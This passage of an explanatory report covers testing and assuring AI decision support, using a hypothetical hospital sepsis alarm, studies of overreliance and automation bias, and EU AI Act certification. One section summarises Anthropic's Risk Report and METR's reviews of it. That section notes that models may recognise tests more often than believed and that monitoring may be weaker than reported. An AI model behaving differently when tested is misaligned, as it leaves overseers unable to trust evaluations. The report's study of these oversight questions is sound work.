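Suppose the nurses in the example first judge every record alone and get 70 right. They correctly judge 56 of the 80 records that the program gets right and 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong. When the program agrees with them, they keep their answer.

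| Measure | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Underreliance | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 24 (33%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 14 (86%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

Both with and without explanations, six of the wrong answers the nurses followed were mistakes they had already made on their own. The program therefore caused two errors without explanations and eight with them. Counting every wrong answer the nurses followed understates this fourfold increase, because that total rose only from 8 to 14.

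Published figures are hard to compare because researchers use the same words for different calculations. Some count overreliance only among cases where the person initially disagreed with the system. By that method, the nurses' overreliance would be 14% without explanations and 57% with them, instead of 40% and 70%. A board that reads "overreliance of 30%" in a supplier's brochure should ask what the 30% is a percentage of.

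People who commit to an answer before seeing the system's advice may examine that advice more critically than a nurse on a ward, who usually sees the alert first. This method is good for finding out why people change their answers, but it may underestimate how often they will follow a wrong alert in practice.

### The pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI) in decisions with two possible outcomes. People given AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 better than people given the advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). A standard deviation measures how much participants' scores usually vary. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. If participants' accuracy varies by about 11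 percentage points, as in one loan experiment described below, 0.09 standard deviations amounts to one more correct decision in 100.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias, for instance because the researchers excluded participants after assigning them to groups. In those at low risk, they added 0.05, which could easily be chance. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

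The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Differences of this size could be due to chance, so a supplier can't justify an explanation just by naming the method used.

Atf and Lewis found a correlation between explanations and trust, which cannot establish that the explanations caused the trust. Haag compared groups that received different kinds of support, which is much better evidence of cause and effect. But Haag measured only how many decisions were correct, and a small average gain in accuracy can hide a large rise in accepted errors, as in the nurses' example.

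An average can also hide explanations that work well in one setting and badly in another. About half the variation between the results in Haag's comparison reflected real differences rather than chance, though most of this came from five unusual results. Most participants in the field's experiments are laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, who may not know enough to spot an error or have much reason to look for one.

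### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved participants' results, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

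*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a result very similar to the nurses' example. In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another could also consult a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and the other three groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chatbot.

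| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 67% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot that compared the user's reasons with the AI's | 85% | 64% | 26% |
| Chatbot built on a language model | 89% | 63% | 11% |

Every group with explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often, but none was significantly more accurate, and all were less accurate than the AI alone. When people who talked to the language model had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they gave up their answer nearly nine times in ten. They also had the poorest grasp of which facts about an applicant most influenced the AI's recommendations, although they spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the group without explanations. He and colleagues suspect that a fluent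 conversation gives people the illusion that they understand the system. The last column is less precise than the others because each participant saw only a few wrong recommendations, but a fall from 57% to 11% is too large to dismiss.

Explanations can also make people rely too much on an AI system when they are adjusting a number it gives them. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of an AI system. For three applicants, the system's score was 40% lower than it should have been. Participants partly corrected these scores, but those who saw explanations corrected them less. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

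An experiment on classifying prices suggests why the results are mixed. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people AI advice with or without explanations. The explanations directly reduced the adoption of wrong advice. But they also made people think the AI was more competent and bore more of the responsibility for the decision, and people who held these beliefs adopted more wrong advice. These links are less certain than the effect of a randomised treatment, because the researchers measured the beliefs instead of varying them. Still, a nurse who reads four plausible reasons for an alert could easily feel that someone has already checked it.

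### Clinicians and biased models

Clinical knowledge has not reliably protected people from misleading AI advice, though it should make errors easier to spot. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from AI models, some of which were reasonably accurate and some deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the patients' chest X-rays.

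| Support | Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. The clinicians were judging written cases online, so they may have taken less care than they would with real patients, but they also had no alarms to distract them and nobody waiting for them.

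How much doctors trust an AI also affects whether they accept its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave doctors 30 diagnoses to make with simulated AI advice that was right about 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A hospital that only tries to raise trust may therefore lead doctors to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones.

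Another part of the study added short written arguments for the AI's diagnosis. When doctors saw these in every case, their diagnoses became less accurate. The arguments came from a language model, which could generate them for wrong diagnoses as easily as for right ones. Srinivasan and Thomason got better results by showing supporting arguments only when trust was low, and reasons to doubt the AI only when trust was high. The supporting arguments cut underreliance by 13 to 31%, and the reasons for doubt cut overreliance by 10 to 23%, across doctors and a separate group of laypeople.

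A ward could not easily copy this method, because nurses would have to rate their trust after every alert and often don't learn the final diagnosis for days. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but the estimates were too inaccurate to use. Each group also had only 20 doctors, so the results need repeating. The hospital could still use the simpler idea of showing the strongest reason against each alert next to the reasons for it, and test whether that helps.

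### When an explanation makes an error cheap to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Across five studies, 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance because people could quickly see whether it ran through a wall. In easy mazes it made little difference, since people could solve the maze almost as quickly themselves. Explanations that were harder to read worked less well, and people were more careful when a right answer earned them more money.

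This account fits most of the other results. A loan applicant's profile does not reveal whether the applicant will repay, so participants could not use the explanations to prove the AI wrong. With a heat map over a lung image, the doctor still has to do most of the diagnosis. A fluent argument may even make checking harder, because the reader has to find the flaw in it.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed a more successful partnership in quiz tournaments they ran, where 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems built on language models. On one type of question, the players answered 43% correctly on their own, a randomly chosen AI teammate answered 59%, and the teams answered 82%. When an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. They could compare the explanation with the clues in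 front of them in a few seconds.

However, players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, even though coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. All the teams saw explanations, and nobody assigned the different kinds at random, so the tournament can't establish that the cited clues caused the better decisions. The questions also suited teamwork, because their writers had aimed for ones that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone.

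Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that chose a design by user ratings might well reject the most effective one. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a forced pause of ten seconds also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance when trust was low.

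For the sepsis alarm, the supplier should therefore show nurses the main readings and how old each one is, which takes seconds to check, rather than a chart of attributions. If a language model writes the explanation, each claim should link to the entry in the patient's record that supports it.

The alarm produces 1,350 alerts a year. Spending ten minutes on the full record for each would take 225 hours, while a 30-second look at the main readings would take about 11 hours. The quick check won't catch every mistake, because fresh and accurate readings can still lead to a false alert.

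An explanation beside an alert does not directly help the 100 septic patients a year whom the alarm misses, because no alert appears for them. If explanations make nurses trust the alarm more, nurses may also worry less about patients who have no alert. To help the missed patients, the screen would have to show information about every patient, such as "no blood test in the past 12 hours, score unreliable". Few of these experiments have tested anything like this, which is a strong reason for the hospital to run its own test.

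### A test to run before launch

Like the training-room experiment on trust, this test can use old records. It should compare three groups of nurses: one with only the patient's record, one with the record and the alarm, and one with the record, the alarm and its explanations. Nurses in the two groups with the alarm should see its output before they decide, as they would on the ward.

1. Doctors review about 120 old records to establish which patients had sepsis and when it began. A large pool keeps one odd case from deciding the result.
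2. Each nurse receives 40 records: four correct alerts, eight false alerts, 20 patients whom the alarm rightly left alone and eight septic patients it missed. A third of the alerts are then right, close to the 30% expected on the ward.
3. The hospital plants about half the errors and takes the rest from the alarm's real mistakes. To plant one, it alters a copy of a record and runs version 4.1 on it. It might swap in another patient's lactate result to cause a false alert, or enter a normal temperature for a feverish patient to keep the alarm silent. Nurses see whatever explanation the software really gives.
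4. A computer assigns the nurses to the three groups at random. They use the real screen and the ward's muting rule, with realistic time limits and interruptions.
5. The organisers tell nurses in advance that the records contain errors, but not how many or where. Afterwards, they show each nurse which ones they caught.
6. For every record, the software logs whether the nurse would call a doctor, how long the decision took and which readings the nurse opened. Nurses rate their trust only at the end.

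The planted errors are useful because the hospital knows where they are. If nurses open the altered temperature reading and still accept the alarm's silence as correct, the problem is judgement or training. If they never open it, the reading probably needs to be more prominent on the screen.

The test needs more nurses than a supplier's demonstration would. Suppose the board wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 25%. It would need about 150 decisions on wrong outputs in each group if every decision were independent. But decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar, and with eight errors of each kind per nurse, a modest correlation of 0.1 raises the number to about 250. The test would therefore need 32 nurses in each group, or 96 in all. At 90 minutes each, it would take 144 hours of staff time. A hospital that can't spare so many nurses could share the test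 with other hospitals that plan to use the same version.

The board should report false alerts and missed patients separately, because a needless call to a doctor does far less harm than untreated sepsis. Comparing nurses who have the alarm with those who don't measures the harm done when it fails to sound. If nurses without the alarm catch five of the eight septic patients it misses, and nurses with it catch only three, two patients have lost early treatment because the alarm stayed silent. The effect could be worse on the ward, where only about one in 87 silent cases is septic. Missed patients make up a much larger share of silent cases in the test, so nurses there have more reason to be suspicious.

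A short extra round can show whether nurses use the explanations. The organisers pair some correct alerts with explanations that belong to other patients. Raees and Papangelis describe earlier work by Morrison and colleagues on such mismatches, in which the output is right but the explanation is wrong, or the other way round. If nurses follow these alerts just as often and never mention the mismatch, they are probably not using the explanations.

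The board should decide what each result would lead to before anyone sees the data.

| Effect of adding explanations | What the board should do |
|---|---|
| Nurses follow more right outputs and fewer wrong ones | Show the explanations |
| Nurses follow more right outputs and more wrong ones | Leave them out unless the gain clearly outweighs the harm, and ask for reasons that nurses can check |
| Nurses follow fewer right outputs and fewer wrong ones | Leave them out unless the errors avoided outweigh the right outputs lost, and find out what made nurses doubt the alarm |
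| No clear change | Keep them off the main screen, but available for investigations |

The board can weigh gains against harm using a choice it has already made. When it lowered the alarm's threshold on surgical wards, it accepted about 14 extra false alerts for each additional septic patient found, so it could count a missed septic patient as at least 14 times as bad as a needless call to a doctor. If trust ratings rise but the weighted total of missed patients and needless calls does not fall, the explanations have increased trust in the alarm without making it safer to use.

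A 90-minute test can't show whether nurses become less attentive after months of alerts, so the hospital has to keep monitoring how they use the alarm after launch. It should also repeat the test when the supplier changes the explanations, even if the model stays the same.

Other organisations can adapt the method. The benefits authority could give caseworkers old claims in which the tool has counted the same income twice, and see whether they notice the error before refusing a claim. The grid operator could plant a faulty voltage reading in a control-room simulator. If control-room staff have 20 seconds to stop the controller and need 40 to read its explanation, they will have to rely on the blocking device, and the explanation should go in the log.

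## Assembling the evidence and having it judged

The hospital's board now has the results of a year-long silent trial, a comparison of patient groups, a test with 96 nurses, a red team's report, and minutes of meetings with patients' representatives. No single document is enough for the board to decide whether to switch on version 4.1. Someone has to explain how the results bear on that decision, and someone else should look for flaws in the reasoning.

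### An assurance case for the alarm

Engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The writer states a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and writes down the doubt that would defeat each one. Britain required such arguments for offshore oil platforms after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. England's health service has long required one from suppliers of clinical software and another from the organisations that use it.

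The board's top claim could be that septic adults on the general wards get treatment earlier with version 4.1 than they would without it, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The table breaks this claim down, using the lower threshold the board chose for surgical wards.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm detects at least 80% of septic patients and raises at most 1,300 false alerts a year | Silent trial: 420 of 500 detected, 1,235 false alerts | The board chose the surgical threshold from the same trial, so the surgical result may be too good |
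| No group of patients fares much worse than the rest | Detection rates by ward, sex, age and ethnicity | Doctors overlook sepsis in one group, so its missed cases never reached the records |
| Nurses make fewer harmful mistakes with the alarm than without it | Test with 96 nurses | Nurses stop paying attention after months of false alerts |
| If the alarm loses its data, staff notice and go back to regular checks | Planned switch-off | The exercise took place on a weekday afternoon, with extra staff |
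| An intruder cannot silence the alarm unnoticed | Red team's report | The team had two days and no access to the design |
| Patients' representatives accept the remaining risk | Cost calculations and minutes | The representatives saw figures for the whole hospital but not for surgical patients |

The board need not reject a case because of a doubt. It can collect more evidence, narrow the claim (by leaving the alarm off at night, for instance), or accept the doubt in writing. Collecting more evidence is sometimes slow. Three more months on the surgical wards would add only about 25 septic patients, and a detection rate of 80% among them would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points. That would be precise enough to reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one.

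### The step that is missing

A reviewer could find the evidence in every row sound and still reject this case, because none of the six sub-claims concerns timing, so all of them can be true while the top claim is false. In the silent trial, an alert counts as a success if the patient had sepsis, even if a doctor had ordered antibiotics an hour earlier. This worry is realistic, since Epic's first model did much worse when researchers counted only predictions made before doctors acted.

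The reviewer can check this without a new trial. Staff did not see the alerts during the silent trial, so their records show when they acted without them. Suppose they had already ordered a blood culture or antibiotics before the first alert in 300 of the 420 detected cases. The alarm could then have led to earlier treatment for at most 120 patients, or 24% of those with sepsis. There would be about ten false alerts for each patient who might benefit, compared with three for each detected case. The board might still approve the alarm, but it would be much less useful than if every detection could have led to earlier treatment.

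To find gaps like this, a reviewer asks at each level whether everything below could be true and the claim above still false. People who have already decided that a system is safe rarely ask this. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had already produced a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the company had left over 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. The board should therefore worry if the supplier lists no unresolved doubts, and should read any such list before the summary.

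### Checklists, expert panels and certificates

An organisation can judge its own evidence or ask others to do it, and the results mean quite different things.

| Form | Who judges | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI checklist | The organisation itself | Someone considered the listed risks |
| Z-Inspection | Outside specialists from several fields | The specialists examined this use and recorded the problems they found |
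| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The organisation has procedures for managing AI and appears to follow them |
| EU conformity assessment | The provider or an outside body | The system meets the legal requirements, as the assessor reads them |

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a 2020 checklist from the EU's expert group. One question is whether the organisation has a procedure to keep users from relying too much on the system. A supplier could answer yes because its manual contains a warning, and so could a hospital that had measured overreliance, changed the screen and measured again. Di Scala and colleagues observe that ALTAI and similar tools mostly identify risks and remain high-level, and that ALTAI's glossary leaves room for interpretation. The list is useful early in development, when it can prompt developers to consider questions such as what nurses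 do when the alarm is silent, and they can still change the design. It is weak evidence for approval because nobody outside the organisation has to check the answers.

Z-Inspection is a review method run by an international network of researchers. A team first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees on what to examine. It then works through situations where the system could cause harm, links each problem to the EU's seven requirements, and makes recommendations. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Roberto Zicari and colleagues applied the method to software in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Their team included doctors, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

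The Copenhagen software had appeared to outperform dispatchers in a test on old recordings. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests among flagged calls when they saw the alerts and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. A purely technical review might have considered only the recordings. Zicari's team considered why dispatchers might ignore an alert, and pointed out that when they disagreed with one, nobody could tell them the reason for it. The team also asked whether the software would serve callers with a strong accent or little Danish equally well. Similar questions would help the hospital, where a nurse may also have to decide whether to act on an alarm when the patient looks fine.

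In *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025), the initiative's members argue for their method because it exposes conflicts that a checklist can hide, such as one between how accurate a diagnostic system is and how well it can be explained. They also ask whose values an assessment reflects if patients and nurses take no part. But they concede there is little evidence on how such assessments affect long-term performance or public trust in real clinics. Although a panel can discover a problem nobody had thought of, it can't measure the alarm's detection rate by discussion.

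ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers the organisation, so it does not show that any particular product works. A supplier could hold one while selling an alarm that misses half of septic patients, provided it had followed its procedures and recorded the result. Buscemi and colleagues note that the standard sets requirements for processes but does not specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act's requirements.

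The certificate still gives the board some evidence, because a supplier with working procedures is more likely to record complaints and to warn customers about a faulty update. The board should read the certificate's scope statement, because a company can certify one office or product line and advertise the result everywhere.

### When the provider may assess itself

EU law requires a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, before a high-risk system goes on sale. Who carries it out depends on the type of system.

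| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm, as a medical device | A notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved |
| Grid controller and housing-benefit tool | The provider |
| Listed biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and planned monitoring of the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. An authority can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to approve them first.

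The notified body that examines the alarm as a medical device will also examine it against the AI Act once the Act's duties start. It can see the training and test data and demand further tests. If the supplier's own tests don't satisfy it, it must run tests itself, and as a last resort it can examine the trained model. Its certificate lasts for up to five years and can be renewed. The certificate confirms that the product meets the law when used according to its instructions, but it doesn't cover whether this hospital's nurses are too busy to answer 1,655 alerts a year, so the board still needs its own assurance case.

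To an affected person, it is odd that a tool that can cost a family its rent money needs no outside assessment, although the authority that uses it must assess its effects on basic rights. Lawmakers limited outside assessment at first because few certifiers had experience with AI outside regulated products. An inexperienced assessor might give false assurance, so that is a fair reason for a transition, but a poor reason for an authority to skip an outside review it could afford. The authority can require a review in the purchase contract and have the reviewers run the tool on old claims themselves.

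### Proving compliance without the standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to make this more predictable. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, while the others were still in development.

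The finished standard covers how a provider organises its work, including who approves a design, how staff manage data and what happens after an incident. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a similar subject but does not bring the legal presumption. Neither helps the alarm's supplier show that a detection rate of 84% is "appropriate" accuracy under the Act. The supplier has to argue from the Act's wording on accuracy, data, human oversight and the rest of Articles 9 to 15.

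Following a standard is voluntary, so a provider can comply without one. It needs a written argument for each requirement. For accuracy, the alarm's supplier could proceed as follows:

1. State how it reads the requirement. It might hold that accuracy is appropriate if the alarm finds clearly more septic patients than the method hospitals already use, at the same rate of false alerts.
2. Give the comparison. On the hypothetical figures used earlier, before the board lowered the surgical threshold, the alarm detected 80% and a simple scorecard 76%.
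3. Attach the test records, including results by group and the cases in which the alarm gave no score.
4. Name any existing standard or European draft it followed, such as ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices, and explain where it departed from it.
5. Set a date to compare all this with the finished standard.

The first step carries most of the risk. One notified body may consider an advantage of four percentage points too small, while another may accept it. The supplier should agree with its assessor, in writing, on how to interpret the requirement before running the expensive trials. A provider that assesses itself has nobody to ask, and could learn years later that an authority interprets the requirement differently. If standards for biometric systems are missing, the provider cannot assess itself unless the Commission has adopted substitute specifications.

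The standards may not give suppliers the figures they want. A standard can require everyone to measure detection in the same way, which would help a board compare products, without specifying how many missed patients are acceptable.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

A reviewer judges both whether the conclusion is probably true and whether the evidence offered establishes it, and readers easily confuse the two judgments. A clear example from outside medicine is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which comes close to a public assurance case for the company's AI models. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The report then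 lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its judgement of that part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

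The reason for agreeing determines how long the agreement lasts. If the reason is a model's limited capability, it expires when a stronger model arrives. The hospital could face a similar problem. A reviewer might conclude that the sepsis alarm is safe enough, mainly because nurses check every patient every four hours and would find most of the cases it misses. If the board heard only "safe enough" and cut the nurses' rounds to save money, it would remove the main reason for the reviewer's conclusion. An approval should therefore record the facts it depends on, and lapse when one of them changes.

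Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, they could find weaknesses in the argument and evidence it presented, but not evidence that the company had never written down. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the conclusions did not change before release.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, though it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR discloses in the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*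 (2026), that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust.

### Box-ticking, paying clients and paper evidence

Brodersen and colleagues warn that organisations may treat the AI Act as a formality and appear to comply without finding the harms. They add that this could tie up clinics in paperwork and, at worst, make systems less trustworthy. They recommend a sincere commitment to the values behind the law, but a board cannot verify that. A better remedy is to accept a ticked item only if it comes with a named person, a date and a result that could have been bad. "We tested the fallback" does not meet that standard. "On 3 March the ward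 noticed the failure after 11 minutes, and our limit was five" does, with a name attached, even though the ward missed its limit. Checklists are still useful because even experts forget things, and an omission is easier to spot on a list than in a 300-page file.

The more serious objection is that money can influence certification. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), 15 people who work in or around the technology industry described how companies get certified. Some reported that auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, which gave the company a chance to influence it. Interviewees also said that bonuses could depend on obtaining a certificate, and that auditors checked whether documents existed more than whether they were good. Eleven of the 15 thought the system relied too much on good faith, but only two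 spoke of financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks in Ireland and the UK, none had auditing as their main job, and some of their examples concerned information-security certificates. The interviews therefore show that these practices occur, but not how often.

Early discussion between auditor and client can be legitimate, since it can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the report. METR made small changes to its October review after comments from Anthropic, but it disclosed them. A board can ask any assessor for both the first draft and the final version of its findings.

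Reviewers who take no fee can still be too close to the company they review. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. These requirements don't cover social ties, and a company that grants access can also withdraw it.

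METR's record is some evidence against the charge that closeness makes it lenient. Besides the October criticism, METR (2026) found in May that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. But METR can't order anyone to stop, whereas a notified body can refuse a certificate and a regulator can take a product off the market.

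Another answer is to publish the evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read the findings and form their own view. This would also expose lenient evaluators, since anyone could compare their verdicts with their evidence. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" companies' safety claims makes sense yet, because the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. The November redactions show how far a company can limit such openness. The supplier of a sepsis alarm has less to keep secret, so a hospital should be suspicious if the supplier won't publish the alarm's detection rates, definitions and test methods.

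Even an independent assessor can be misled by relying on documents. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. The assessors had reviewed the design file and the company's quality system, but had not tested the implants. After the fraud came to light in 2010, the EU rewrote its medical device law to require unannounced visits and tests of samples. The equivalent for software is to test the copy running on the hospital's server, which may differ from the copy the supplier sent for assessment.

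AI assessments can easily repeat the mistake. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human oversight, and all seven are controls rather than tests. One is to confirm that a person can take over from the system at any time. An assessor could tick it after seeing the override button, without learning whether nurses press it when they should. The paper rightly describes controls and tests as complementary, because only documents can show who approved a change or where the training data came from. But when a claim is about what people or software will do, the board should accept a document only as a guide to the test, and ask for the test result.

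## Supervising the system in use and deciding when to stop it

Suppose the board approves version 4.1 and the hospital switches the alarm on. Nurses can overrule any alert, and an assessor has confirmed that the override button exists. The button protects patients only if nurses know when to press it. It can't help septic patients whom the alarm never flags, so someone also has to check whether the alarm misses more of them than it did in the trial.

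### What the law requires of a supervisor

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable supervisors to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking
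- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this supervision particularly targets risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Supervisors therefore have to catch the errors that design and testing did not remove, which are likely to be hard to catch.

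According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer such as the hospital must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that firms often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart that makes the ward sister responsible for the alarm doesn't show whether she has time to check an alert or has ever overruled one.

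Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty to keep supervisors "aware" of it is weak. The duty falls on the provider, but much of the bias arises at the deployer, where staffing and time pressure affect how carefully people check. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that bias distorted a decision usually requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on the bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. The hospital's test with planted errors avoids the problem of proof because the organisers know the right answers in advance.

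### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half the doctors, who scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small and used written cases, but the doctors had far more AI training than most nurses will get before using a sepsis alarm.

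Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but less than one might hope. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). In the main part of the study, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
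|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, but their accuracy differed when the suggestions were wrong, which is when a supervisor is needed. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that junior staff were as good as senior staff.

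Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not alert them. Earlier reviews they summarise found that people rely more on a system when its output is harder to verify and when they are overloaded. Greater accuracy can also make automation bias worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Romeo and Conti conclude that the most promising remedy is getting users to verify outputs themselves.

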